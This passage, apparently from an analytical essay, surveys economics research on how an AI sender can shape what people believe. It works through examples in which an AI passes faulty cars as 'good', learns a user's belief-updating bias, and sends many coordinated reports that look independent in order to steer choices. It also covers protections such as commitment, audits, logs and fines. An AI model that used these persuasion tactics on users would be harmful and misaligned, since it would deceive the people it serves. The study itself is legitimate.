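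Such studies need not look like propaganda. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2024), in a summary also titled *Persuasion in veto bargaining*, suggest that a lobbyist could get the same effect by asking a suitable think tank for its endorsement. If the legislature is friendly, the lobbyist would pick a think tank that supports deregulation in all but catastrophic cases. The lobbyist would need a more centrist think tank to persuade a more sceptical legislature, because its approval carries more weight.

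### Whether the order matters

An AI might write its offer after seeing the study's result, or have to write it beforehand. Seeing the result first cannot hurt the AI, since it could ignore the result. When the official's loss is squared, it doesn't help either, because the AI makes only one positive offer anyway. It can write that offer in advance and accept a veto if the study goes badly.

The order of the offer and the study result can matter if the official's loss grows in proportion to distance. Suppose the AI's loss does too, and the official's ideal point is 0.5 with probability 0.3 and 0.1 otherwise. By Kim and colleagues' formulas, the AI's best study reports "high" whenever the ideal point is 0.5 and in five out of seven cases when it is 0.1. The result is "high" 80 percent of the time, and the official will then accept 0.5. After "low", she knows her ideal point is 0.1 and will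 accept 0.2. An AI that sees the result first can offer 0.5 after "high" and 0.2 after "low", for an average policy of 0.44. An AI that has to write its offer first proposes 0.5, which the official vetoes after "low", so the average policy is 0.40. The official's expected gain is 0 either way.

Two signals may also be too few in this setting. Kim and colleagues give an example with three possible ideal points. In it, the AI gets an average policy of 0.14 by revealing everything, but at most about 0.133 with any two-signal study.

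### A seller who sets the price

Sellers can often take the whole gain from trade by simpler means. Suppose a buyer's value for an object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the object costs the seller nothing. The total gain from trade is 0.5 on average. If the buyer learns nothing about her value, the seller can charge 0.5, and she will always buy. The seller can also tell her exactly what the object is worth to her and charge that. Either way, on average the seller gets 0.5 and the buyer gets 0. Lewis and Sappington (1994), in *Supplying Information to Facilitate Price Discrimination*, likewise find that in many settings a seller does best by giving buyers either the best available information about their tastes or none. Kim and colleagues explain that the official is harder to exploit than the buyer because a higher price hurts every buyer, whereas a larger policy change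 may be what the official wants.

If the AI also set the price in the car sale, its reasons for sending misleading evidence would change. Suppose the original price just covers what each car costs the AI, and the AI now wants profit instead of acceptances. It can tell the truth about every car and add 1 to the price. Buyers take the 30 sound cars in 100, and the AI earns 30, which is the entire gain available. Nobody buys a faulty car, so no buyer is worse off in any actual case than if she had refused, and even guarantee (c) holds. But no buyer is better off either. When the price was fixed, the AI used up the buyers' gain by mixing in faulty cars, while here it takes the same gain openly through the price. A rule requiring honesty about the cars would stop the AI from mixing in faulty ones but not from raising the price.

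A seller with several products can also take the whole expected gain by giving the buyer only partial information. In an example from *Multi-Dimensional Screening with Endogenous Information Disclosure* (2025), a buyer values two items at 10 and 0, at 6 and 7, or at 0 and 10. The seller tells her only which item she would prefer. If she prefers the first, she will pay 10 for it. If she prefers the second, she will pay its average value to her, which is 8.5 if the last two cases are equally likely. The recommendation is true and helpful, but on average she gains nothing from the purchase. This doesn't work for every set of values, and the paper also gives a two-item case in which the seller cannot take everything.

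A seller who has to post the same prices for everyone is more restricted. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2022) study such a seller in *Screening with Persuasion*. The seller offers goods of different quality and controls what buyers learn about their own taste for quality. Suppose the cheap item has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.25. A buyer who has learned that quality is worth 0.75 per unit to her could buy it and gain 0.5, so any better item must leave her at least that much. Economists call this gain an information rent. The seller reduces it by telling buyers less, grouping people with similar tastes together and offering each group one item. In some cases the most profitable menu has a single item.

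The seller doesn't need to know in advance how tastes vary. Balcan, Pagare and Singh (2026) show in *Learning to Price with Persuasion* that an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal combination of menu and recommendations from a sample of buyers' values, or by watching what buyers choose. The number of sampled values it needs to get within ε of the highest possible revenue grows roughly as 1/ε³. They suggest that platforms already have such data, and mention a shopper who found that the grocery chain Kroger held a 62-page profile of her.

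### What leaves the human a share

The official gained 4/27 when she alone knew her ideal point, because the AI had to make the same offer whatever her ideal point was. Private knowledge protects a buyer in the same way. If only she knows her value, the seller charges 0.5 and she buys half the time, for an average gain of 0.125.

The buyer can gain even more by knowing less. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) work out the signal that is best for her when the seller sets the price in response. This imprecise signal makes every price from about 0.2 to 0.87 equally profitable for the seller, who then charges the lowest. She always buys, and her average gain is about 0.3. Because she buys whatever the signal shows, it helps her only by lowering the price.

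This requires the seller to know, before setting the price, how the buyer will learn. If she buys her information privately, she can do much worse. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) finds that as the cost of this information falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the worst one possible with free information. Cheap independent advice therefore does not guarantee her the 0.3.

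People may also give away their private knowledge. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, consider a buyer who can prove facts about her own value before the seller names a price. If she proves everything, the seller charges her full value. She can do well by proving less, for example that her value lies in a certain range, but her gain depends on how the seller interprets her silence. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) describes the bad case, in which the seller assumes that anyone who reveals nothing has the highest possible value, so every buyer reveals everything and gains nothing from the purchase. Under a single price of 0.5, a buyer with a value of 0.9 would have gained 0.4.

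That example favours a rule against tailored offers, but tailoring doesn't always hurt buyers. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) shows that when a seller learns about buyers and charges different groups different prices, buyers can get none, some or all of the gain above what the seller would earn from a single price, depending on what the seller learns. An AI that chose what to learn for its own benefit would choose information that left buyers with none of that gain.

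Privacy rules may not prevent that. Kuwahara and Mikami (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare*, consider a platform that is not allowed to tell a seller anything about any individual buyer's taste. With several buyers, exactly the same divisions of the gain are possible as without this restriction. The platform can still reveal how buyers' tastes are related. For example, two buyers might each be equally likely to prefer red or blue, independently of each other. If the seller learns that their tastes match, it learns something about the pair without learning anything about either buyer alone.

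Bargaining power is a more direct protection. Suppose the official could amend the AI's proposal after seeing the evidence, instead of only accepting or rejecting it, while the AI could still withdraw it. She would move any positive offer to her expected ideal point, and the AI would prefer that to the status quo. The AI would therefore choose a different study, and by Kim and colleagues' method, its new cutoff would be about −0.15. The rule would change about 58 percent of the time, to about 0.42 instead of 0.67. Her average gain would be about 0.10, though she would still know only what the AI chose to show her.

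## Whether the AI is bound to its signal policy

Under its best policy in the car sale, the AI has to report "bad" for 40 of the 70 faulty cars and lose those sales. If nothing bound the AI to this policy, it would do better to report "good" for those cars too. Buyers who still believed the AI was following the policy would then buy all 100 cars, gaining 1 on each of 30 cars and losing 1 on each of the other 70, an average loss of 0.4 per car.

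Buyers who saw the AI's incentive would not believe that it was following its policy. They would expect it to call every car "good", so they would learn nothing from the report and would refuse to buy. The AI therefore sells no cars if it is free to report whatever it likes, compared with 60 if it is bound to its policy.

### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced a model in which the sender learns the state and then sends whichever message serves it best, given how the receiver will respond. In equilibrium, the receiver interprets each message correctly, and neither side can gain by changing its own behavior.

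Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that there is always an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing. If the sender always wants the receiver to accept, there is no other kind. The AI would never send a message that led to a lower chance of a sale than another message would, so all the messages it sends must lead to the same chance. If that chance were above zero, every message it sends would have to leave the buyer with a posterior of at least 0.5. But her posteriors average to 0.3, so the chance must be zero.

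An AI can convey some information when the two sides partly agree. Suppose a hospital has to choose a dose between 0 and 1, and the best dose is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The AI knows the best dose but always wants the hospital to give 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the dose given and the dose it wants. The hospital could not trust an exact figure, because the AI would inflate it.

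However, the AI can credibly report whether the best dose is above or below 0.3. The hospital then gives the middle of the remaining range, either 0.65 or 0.15. If the best dose is exactly 0.3, the AI wants 0.4, halfway between those two doses, so it has no preference between them. Below 0.3 it prefers the smaller dose and above 0.3 the larger, so it has no reason to lie. This crude report cuts the hospital's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. If the AI wanted a dose at least 0.25 above the best one, no report would be credible.

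### When there is more than one way to accept

A seller with several products can sometimes be believed even though it always wants a sale. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller offers two goods to a buyer who will take at most one. The value to her of each good and of her outside option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only she knows what her outside option is worth. The seller earns 1 from either sale, so it can truthfully tell her which good is worth more to her. The better good is worth 2/3 on average, so she buys two-thirds of the time instead of half, and her average gain rises from 0.125 to about 0.22.

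The seller there doesn't care which good the buyer takes, but the think tank in Lipnowski and Ravid's (2020) *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* prefers one reform to the other. It gets 1 if a lawmaker passes reform 1, 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, and 0 if the lawmaker keeps the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4.

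If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would recommend reform 2 every time. It can gain credibility by making that recommendation less informative. It recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also one time in three when reform 1 is good. After hearing a recommendation of reform 2, the lawmaker believes with probability 3/4 that reform 2 is good. The lawmaker is then indifferent and passes it half the time, which is worth 1 to the think tank on average. Recommending reform 1 is also worth 1, because the lawmaker always follows that recommendation, so the think tank has no reason to prefer either message.

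If the think tank could commit to its signal policy, it could use the same recommendations, and the lawmaker would follow both. The think tank would get 5/3 instead of 1. The lawmaker would gain nothing, because passing reform 2 at a posterior of 3/4 is worth no more to the lawmaker than keeping the status quo.

Lipnowski and Ravid generalize this comparison using a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior. With commitment, the sender can join any two points on the graph with a straight line, and its expected payoff is the line's height at the prior. With cheap talk, the line must be level because every message must give the sender the same payoff. In the car sale, no level line above zero passes over the prior of 0.3, so all 60 of the AI's sales depend on commitment.

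These equilibria may be fragile. The think tank has to choose its messages differently in the two states, although it doesn't care about the state. Wolitzky notes that if it had slight extra preferences, those might determine its messages instead. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) examines small changes in the information the two sides have. With two states, the sender's payoff survives such changes if it can get that payoff without saying anything, or if one of its two messages makes the receiver certain of the state. The think tank meets the second condition because it recommends reform 1 only when that reform is good.

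### Checking part of the policy

People can often check something about an AI's messages without seeing its whole policy. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, assume that the receivers see how often the sender uses each message. A university's grade distribution may be public, for example, while its grading standards are not. The paper's main example is a used-car sale with the same odds as the one here. Buyers expect 60 percent of cars to pass an inspection, so if the seller passed every car, they would notice and stop trusting the result.

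The seller could still change which cars pass. In Lin and Liu's example, a sale is worth 2 to the seller, an unsold sound car is worth 1 and an unsold faulty car is worth 0. The seller can fail all 30 sound cars and pass 60 of the 70 faulty ones. The pass rate is still 60 percent, but the seller's total from the 100 cars rises from 120 to 150, and every buyer gets a faulty car. Buyers who foresee the swap refuse, so no cars are sold.

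An AI that cares only about acceptances is indifferent to the swap. Lin and Liu show that such a sender can do as well with public message frequencies as with full commitment, so the AI still sells 60 cars. But because it is indifferent, even a slight wish to keep the sound cars would destroy its credibility. A slight preference for selling them would strengthen it. In another of their examples, a school wants all its students to find jobs but cares more about placing the able ones, so it has no reason to swap them with weaker students.

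The same problem can affect an AI that sets the price. In the earlier example, such an AI did best by telling the truth about every car and charging accordingly. Lin and Liu study a market where a better car is also worth more to the seller if it goes unsold. A fully committed seller would reveal everything there too. But if buyers can see only how often each message is sent, no credible disclosure leaves the seller better off than saying nothing.

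Zhang and colleagues look for policies that an unmonitored sender would have less incentive to abandon. Their condition, *ex-post individual rationality*, is that no signal leaves the sender worse off than if it had said nothing. In their lending example, full disclosure is the adviser's best policy but doesn't meet this condition. The adviser gets nothing when it reveals that a borrower won't repay, whereas silence would have led to a small loan.

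A policy that meets the condition never leads to a refusal. The adviser's best such policy is to identify four in seven of the borrowers who will repay, each of whom then gets a huge loan. The chance of repayment among all the remaining borrowers is exactly 0.3, just enough for a small loan. The adviser earns about 3.6 on average, less than the 5 it would get with full commitment but more than the 1 it would get from silence.

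In what Zhang and colleagues call trading games, the condition does not reduce the sender's payoff. In the main case, the sender is a buyer who controls what the seller learns about her value before it sets a price. Suppose 25 buyers in 100 value an item at 1 and 75 value it at 2. A seller that knows only this charges 2, and no buyer gains. Now suppose a signal groups the 25 low-value buyers with 25 high-value ones. The seller earns 50 from this group at either price, and by assumption it picks the lower one. The high-value buyers in the group gain 1 each, and nobody does worse than with no signal.

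The condition also leaves the AI no worse off in the car sale, because silence already leads to a refusal, the AI's worst outcome. But this gives buyers little reason to trust the AI, because it still does better by falsely reporting "good" than by reporting "bad".

An AI might also publish one test and keep others secret. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender that learns about the state only through tests. The receiver sees the first test and its result. The sender may then run more tests in private and show only the results it likes, though it cannot falsify them. Drug companies have had similar opportunities to withhold results. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose results had to be reported by law. Only about 41 percent had their results reported on time.

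In the car sale, the AI has no reason to run hidden tests, because the buyer will already buy after a "good" result, and after a "bad" one she knows that the car is faulty, which no further test can change. But suppose the AI is selling a service, and a customer can refuse, sign for two years or sign for three. These choices are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the AI, respectively. The customer signs for two years if her probability that the service is good is at least 1/3, and for three if it is at least 2/3. Her prior is 1/4.

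With full commitment, the AI would bring the customer's belief that the service is good to exactly 1/3 three times in four, for an average payoff of 1.5. But at 1/3, it would have an incentive to run a second, conclusive test and show her the result only if the service was good. A customer who suspects this will count the absence of a second result against the service. Dai and colleagues show that a 50% chance that the AI can run one hidden test is enough to keep its average payoff below 1.5 in every equilibrium.

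The general condition applies when the sender always wants higher actions and better states make those actions more attractive to the receiver. The sender's best public test can leave the receiver with one of several posteriors. If the sender would gain at one or more of these posteriors by proving a state she still thinks possible, it gets less than its commitment payoff under some beliefs she might hold about how many hidden tests it can run. If there is no such posterior, some equilibrium gives the sender its full commitment payoff whatever she believes about that number. The sender also loses nothing if she knows exactly how many tests it can run, because it can run them all, even useless ones, and show her every result.

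Finally, an AI may announce a policy and follow it only some of the time. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, assume that the announced policy produces the message with a known probability, and that otherwise the sender picks the message after seeing the state. The receiver cannot tell which has happened. In the car sale, the AI can make up for its interference by announcing a stricter policy, and it still sells 60 cars as long as it follows the announced policy at least four times in seven. At exactly four in seven, it has to announce complete honesty. Below that, it sells no cars even if it announces complete honesty.

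The receiver can gain when the sender is not fully bound to its signal policy. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a government wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. If the bank always follows the announced policy, the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as without a report. If the bank follows it only two times in three, the government has to commission a fully honest report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

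### What the floor rests on

Weaker commitment often reduced the AI's sales but never left a buyer with correct beliefs below her floor. The proof of the floor requires only that she form the correct posterior after each signal. The average is the same whether the AI is bound to its policy or follows it because the policy happens to suit it. She doesn't need to know the policy for certain, as long as she assigns the right probabilities to what the AI might be doing.

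| What buyers know or can check | Most cars the AI can sell out of 100 | Buyer's gain per offer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole policy, which binds the AI | 60 | 0 |
| Nothing (cheap talk) | 0 | 0 |
| Message frequencies, and the AI cares only about sales | 60 | 0 |
| Message frequencies, and the AI would rather keep sound cars | 0 | 0 |
| The first test but not later ones | 60 | 0 |
| The announced policy, which the AI follows at least 4 times in 7 | 60 | 0 |
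| The announced policy, which the AI follows less often | 0 | 0 |

Commitment does not give her this protection if her beliefs are wrong. If an AI is permanently bound to pass 60 faulty cars and no sound ones, but buyers believe that half of the passing cars are sound, they will see the pass rate they expected, buy all 60 and lose 1 on each. Or suppose buyers think an AI follows its announced policy nine times in ten, when it does so only half the time. If the AI chose the policy to fit their belief, about 48 faulty cars will get a "good" report along with the 30 sound ones, and buyers will lose about 0.18 per offer.

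A buyer is therefore safer with correct beliefs about an AI that can say anything than with false beliefs about an AI that cannot deviate from its signal policy. In the car sale, commitment increases what the AI can get people to accept and gives them nothing in return. The best argument for demanding commitment anyway is practical, because people can hardly form correct beliefs about a policy that may change before the next offer.

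### What could bind a real AI

Many AI systems run on a large set of learned numbers, called weights. If a developer freezes the weights, the system will respond to a given input with the same probabilities every time. But the input may include instructions, stored memories and documents that the buyer never sees. A dealer could privately instruct a frozen model to report "good" more often, which would change the signal policy the buyer faces without changing the weights.

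No one can simply read a rule such as "pass three faulty cars in seven" from the AI's weights, but an auditor could measure the rate by showing the AI many cars of known condition and counting its reports. That would tell the buyer what she needs to know, even if nobody could explain how the AI decides. This works only if the AI treats the auditor's cars as it treats cars for sale. The measurement must also be accurate, because the AI's best policy leaves the buyer no margin. If she underestimates the number of faulty cars that get a "good" report by one in 100 offers, she falls below her floor.

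A published specification resembles the announced policy in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, and its value depends on how often the system follows it. Logs could help to establish how often it does. A log of messages alone shows the buyer only how often each message is sent, and an AI can keep those frequencies the same while substituting faulty cars for sound ones. A log that also records each car's true condition would expose the substitution. A log of every test would prevent the AI from hiding bad results.

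Repeated dealings can take the place of a formal commitment. Suppose buyers learn each car's condition after the sale and never trust the AI again if it has called a faulty car "good". A lie gains the AI 1 immediately, while staying honest earns it an average of 0.3 on each later car. The AI does better by staying honest if it values earnings from each car at least 77 percent as much as earnings from the one before.

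The AI's best policy is also harder to sustain through reputation, because it sometimes calls for reporting "good" on a faulty car. Buyers can't tell these planned reports from lies. To stop the AI from lying about every faulty car, they have to punish each "good" report on a faulty car by enough to cancel the gain from the sale. The AI then earns nothing from faulty cars on average, so it can do no better than to sell the 30 sound ones honestly. Lipnowski and Ravid report a more general result by Best and Quigley, that a long-lived sender facing a series of short-lived receivers can credibly use only policies without a random element, unless a suitable mediator handles the messages. An AI that depends on its reputation can thus leave the buyer with a gain of 0.3 per offer, while one with perfect commitment would leave her with none.

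*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models trust in a sender, here the AI, as a public score that rises and falls with the sender's reports. In the limiting case it studies, the sender cannot gain by repeatedly building trust and then exploiting it. The paper contrasts this with earlier models, in some of which trust does move in cycles or the sender resorts to short-sighted deception. Updates add a further difficulty, because a new version may inherit its predecessor's reputation without its policy, and a version about to be replaced has no future sales to protect.

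Penalties can work even on an AI with no future sales to protect. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie. Suppose an auditor inspects some of the cars after the sale and fines the AI for each false "good". If the expected fine is larger than the AI's gain from a sale, the AI tells the truth, and the buyer gets the full 0.3. If the expected fine is half that gain, the AI goes back to lying about three of every seven faulty cars. Buyers who hear "good" are then indifferent and buy half the time, so they gain nothing.

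### Warnings that nobody acts on

A lack of credibility can also hurt people when the AI wants exactly what they want. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot's sensors may show that a shelf bracket is failing, which the human operator can't see from the floor. The retrieval is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound, but −840 if it is failing, because the stack will probably topple. The operator puts the chance of a failing bracket at 0.3.

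The robot can go ahead, or it can ask the operator at a cost of 100. If it asks, she can let it continue or stop it, and stopping is worth 0 before the cost of asking. The robot and the operator receive the same payoff. Her prior chance of a failing bracket is 0.3, so the retrieval's expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would let the robot continue. She would stop it only if she put the chance of a failing bracket above about 0.34.

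If she doesn't treat the robot's question as evidence about the bracket, she will let it continue whether it asks or not. The robot predicts this and doesn't ask, since asking would only lower its payoff. It then pulls down the stack, even though it knows the danger and would prefer to avoid it. If both understood that the robot asks only when a bracket is failing, she would stop it every time it asked, and her average payoff would be 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271 instead of 49.

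The operator still gets her floor of 49, so she loses only the benefit of the robot's knowledge. The failure also depends on her ignoring the question, which she would have good reason not to do if she knew that the robot shared her goals. Tong finds that repetition can solve the problem. The operator may learn from toppled stacks, or the robot may keep asking until she takes its questions seriously. In the second case, Tong assumes that she adjusts one round late, so the robot has to accept the loss from a question she ignores before it can ask one she acts on.

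Tong's robot can act without asking. Under the consent rule, it would have to ask before every retrieval, so its question would no longer indicate danger, and an operator who expected to gain 49 would approve. To warn her, the robot would need a separate signal that she knew it used only for failing brackets.

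## People who misread the evidence

A buyer who knows the AI's signal policy and updates correctly cannot fall below her floor on average. Other buyers can, depending mostly on whether their mistakes make them easier or harder to persuade.

The simplest mistake is to believe whatever one hears. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) defines a naive receiver as one who takes a message at face value, without correcting for the sender's strategy. When such a buyer hears "good", she concludes that the car is sound, so the AI does best to call every car "good". She then buys every car and loses 0.4 on average. She would still buy even if the AI published this policy and followed it exactly.

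Better-informed buyers can protect literal believers if the AI has to send everyone the same reports. If it calls three in seven faulty cars "good", both groups accept 60 offers in 100. If it calls every car "good", only the literal believers buy, so the AI gains from doing this only if they make up more than 60 percent of its customers. If they make up less, the AI does better with the first policy, and they break even. But an AI that can tell the two groups apart can use a separate policy for each, and the literal believers then lose 0.4 again.

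A smaller naive group can matter in other settings. *Troll Farms* (2024) considers voters who update their beliefs as if the sender had no troll farm. Even a small share of these voters can change which messages are best for the sender, but if messages are costly, a small enough share makes no difference.

### Moving too little

Many people do respond to evidence, but less than they should. Pan and colleagues suggest that people may treat an algorithm's advice this way, because they stay close to their earlier judgment or only partly trust the explanation. In their model, a person's belief moves a fixed fraction k of the right distance. If her prior is p and the correct posterior is q, she ends up believing

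b = p + k(q − p).

Let k be the fraction of the correct update that the car buyer makes, so she updates correctly when k = 1 and ignores the evidence when k = 0. To bring her from 0.3 to her threshold of 0.5, the AI needs evidence that would take a correct reasoner from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.2/k.

If k is 1/2, the correct posterior has to be 0.7. Of 70 cars, 21 are sound and 49 are faulty, and the AI can report "good" for all the sound ones and only 9 of the faulty ones. She buys those 30 cars, 3/7 of the total, and her average gain is 12/70, or about 0.17. A perfect reasoner facing an AI that had adapted to her would gain nothing.

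Pan and colleagues prove that this kind of under-reaction never takes a person below her floor, whatever the signal policy. A short version of the proof looks at one signal at a time. Let g be the expected advantage of the option she picks over the one she would have picked with no signal. For a given pair of options, g changes in a straight line as the probability changes, so

g(b) = (1 − k) × g(p) + k × g(q).

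She picks the best option at her belief b, so g(b) is at least 0. Her original choice was best at the prior, so g(p) is at most 0. When k is between 0 and 1, g(q) is therefore at least 0, which means her choice is at least as good under the correct posterior as the one she would have made without the signal. If she accepts despite giving her unfavorable prior too much weight, the evidence must be more than strong enough to justify accepting.

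She can still miss out on useful information. If k is below 2/7, even conclusive proof leaves her belief below 0.5, so she refuses every car and gains nothing. If k is exactly 2/7, she accepts a car only on conclusive proof and gains the full 0.3.

### Moving too far

Pan and colleagues' model stops at k = 1. Letting k exceed 1, while keeping beliefs between 0 and 1, extends the formula to over-reaction. A buyer with k = 2 reaches a belief of 0.5 that a car is sound when the correct posterior is 0.4. The AI reports "good" for all 30 sound cars and 45 of the 70 faulty ones. She buys those 75 cars, and her average loss is 0.15.

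| How far her belief moves (k) | Correct posterior the AI needs | Offers she accepts | Her average gain per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/7 of the right distance | 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 1/2 of the right distance | 0.7 | 43% | 0.17 |
| The right distance | 0.5 | 60% | 0 |
| Twice the right distance | 0.4 | 75% | −0.15 |

The proof fails here because 1 − k is negative. She gives her prior too little weight, so she may accept an offer that a correct reasoner would refuse. As k grows, her acceptance rate approaches 100 percent and her average loss approaches 0.4, the same as for the literal believer.

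The assumption that people over-react by the same factor under every signal policy is stronger than the assumption that they under-react by the same factor. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models people who suspect that the evidence may not have come from the stated policy. This suspicion can make them under-react to surprising signals under every policy, but it cannot make them over-react under every policy. The losses for k = 2 therefore illustrate what someone who always over-reacted would lose, whereas a real person might over-react only to certain kinds of evidence.

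### An AI that learns the person's bias

The AI's best policy depends on k, which it may not know. If someone under-reacts to evidence, the AI's ignorance of k can help or hurt them. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a product is good with probability 0.1. A small order earns the customer 4 if the product is good and loses her 1 if it is not, while a large order earns her 54 or loses her 51. The AI gets 2 for a small order and 10 for a large one. A customer who updated correctly would place a small order once her probability that the product is good reached 0.2, and a large one once it reached 0.5, so an AI that assumes she updates correctly aims for 0.5.

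If k is 0.2, this evidence raises her belief only to 0.18, and she orders nothing. An AI that knew her bias would give up on the large order and offer stronger evidence for the small one, which would gain her 1/3 on average. But if k is 1/3, the mistaken AI's evidence raises her belief to about 0.23, and she places a small order that gains her 0.3 on average. An AI that knew her bias would have used weaker evidence, and her average gain would have been 0.25.

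An AI that deals with the same person repeatedly can learn k from her answers. The AI makes slightly fewer sales if its evidence is stronger than necessary, but none if the evidence is too weak. Pan and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with strong evidence and weakens it in steps until she refuses. It then returns to the last evidence that worked and weakens it again in much smaller steps.

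The AI's *regret* while learning k is the total amount by which it falls short of what it would have earned if it had known k from the start. Over T offers, regret grows in proportion to log log T, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can make it grow more slowly. In the yes-or-no case, the algorithm needs at most six rounds of narrowing for a million offers and seven for a trillion. These results assume that her bias stays fixed and that the AI already knows her prior and payoffs.

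A person might try to mislead the AI by refusing offers she would like to accept, so that it sends stronger evidence later. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, study this problem when the AI doesn't know her prior. In their example, a language model platform charges a business for each token (roughly, a piece of a word) and always wants the business to continue, even when the request will probably fail. Their algorithm waits for a fixed number of periods before it uses what it learns from an answer, so a false refusal makes the user worse off immediately and can benefit her only later. If she cares less about later payoffs than about present ones, a long enough delay ensures that large deceptions leave her worse off overall. The AI's regret over T offers grows at most in proportion to (log T)², so its average shortfall per offer tends to zero.

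### Many reports, one source

The AI can also exploit someone who reads each report correctly but does not realise that the reports are connected, a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) work out how much an AI or any other sender could gain from it in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*.

Suppose every sound car and about 65 percent of faulty ones pass an inspection. A pass should raise the buyer's probability that the car is sound from 0.3 to about 0.4, so she won't buy on one report. If the AI sends her the same result twice, apparently from two inspectors, she counts it as two independent passes and her probability rises to 0.5. She then buys about 76 cars in 100 and loses 0.16 on average. If the AI sends ten copies, the inspection can pass about 92 percent of faulty cars and still persuade her. She then buys 94 cars in 100, and her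 average loss rises to 0.34.

Repetition turns weak evidence into strong belief, an effect Levy and colleagues call amplification. Weak evidence is also easier to produce for bad offers. An AI that aims only for acceptances just has to repeat the evidence, and with enough copies the acceptance rate approaches 100 percent.

An AI that wants people to be wrong whatever the truth is cannot always succeed just by sending copies of the same report. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red or blue, and a person will bet on a color only if she is at least two-thirds sure of it. The AI wants her to bet on the wrong color. With a single report, the AI must name the right color at least two times in three for her to bet, so it can fool her at most one time in three. If it sends two copies and she treats them as independent, the report needs to be right only 59 percent of the time, and the AI can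 fool her 41 percent of the time.

Adding copies can never make her wrong more than half the time. If "blue" reports were more common when the ball was red than when it was blue, a "blue" report would be evidence for red. She knows how reliable each report is, so she would interpret it that way.

The AI can exceed this limit by making the reports disagree. Suppose it has three reports, each right two-thirds of the time. When the ball is red, half the time all three say "red", and half the time two say "blue" and one says "red". Each report still says "red" two-thirds of the time. When the reports disagree, a person who thinks they are independent lets one "red" cancel one "blue", which leaves one "blue" and a two-thirds probability that the ball is blue. She therefore bets on the wrong color half the time.

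| Reports | How often each is right | What they say when the ball is red | How often she bets wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | "Blue" one time in three | 33% |
| 2 | 59% | The same color, "blue" 41% of the time | 41% |
| 3 | 67% | Half the time all "red", otherwise two "blue" | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | One-third of the time all "red", otherwise six "blue" | 67% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 2% of the time all "red", otherwise 5,009 "blue" | 98% |

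In the last row, the AI uses the same method with more reports. It needs only a small majority for the wrong color, because the person expects independent reports to favor the right one. Unanimous reports in the remaining cases keep each report's overall accuracy at the stated level. With three or more reports, someone who knew how the AI had coordinated them could always work out the true color. For example, a two-to-one majority for blue occurs only when the ball is red.

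Levy and colleagues prove a general result, which they call full manipulation. For each state of the world, the AI can choose any belief it wants the person to hold and, with enough reports, bring her as close as it likes to that belief with a probability approaching 1. It can therefore lead her to the wrong choice in nearly every case, even if she knows the exact accuracy of every source.

They describe their analysis as a worst case, in which the person sees no connection between the reports and the AI can commit to an elaborate scheme and send as many reports as it likes. They do not work out how much harder it would be to fool someone who suspected some coordination. In practice, the number of reports may not limit the AI much, since it could easily write thousands of reviews. The harder part would probably be making them look independent.

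### Reports that arrive one after another

The AI can also use the order of its reports. If a correct reasoner learns for certain that a car is faulty, no later report can change her mind. But a buyer with k = 1/2 who sees the same proof still thinks there is a 0.15 chance that the car is sound. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows that a sender can always use this remaining doubt to get more acceptances in yes-or-no choices like the car sale.

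For example, the AI could give the cars it has reported as "bad" a second test that every sound car would pass and about 3 percent of faulty ones do pass. A pass should raise the buyer's estimate of the probability that the car is sound from 0.15 to 0.85. She raises it only halfway, to 0.5, but that is enough for her to buy. The AI sells about 1.8 more cars per 100 offers, all of them faulty, and her average gain falls from 0.17 to 0.15.

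Azrieli and Das also show that this tactic has a limit. When a car is faulty, evidence cannot raise her average probability that it is sound above the prior of 0.3. She buys when her probability reaches 0.5, so she buys at most 60 percent of faulty cars and at most 72 percent of all cars.

Their argument gives a tighter limit if it uses odds instead of probabilities. Her odds that a faulty car is sound start at 3 to 7, and the average of those odds across faulty cars cannot rise above that, however many reports she sees. She buys only at even odds or better, so she accepts at most three in seven faulty cars, the same as a perfect reasoner. An AI that wants every sale will also sell her all the sound cars, by repeating the proof until she accepts. She therefore still gets at least her floor, although a long enough series of reports can take away part of what she gained by under-reacting.

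People who give too little weight to their prior have no such protection. This mistake, called *base-rate neglect*, is one of several that Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, describes with a rule due to the economist David Grether. The rule is easiest to state in terms of odds:

new odds = (prior odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

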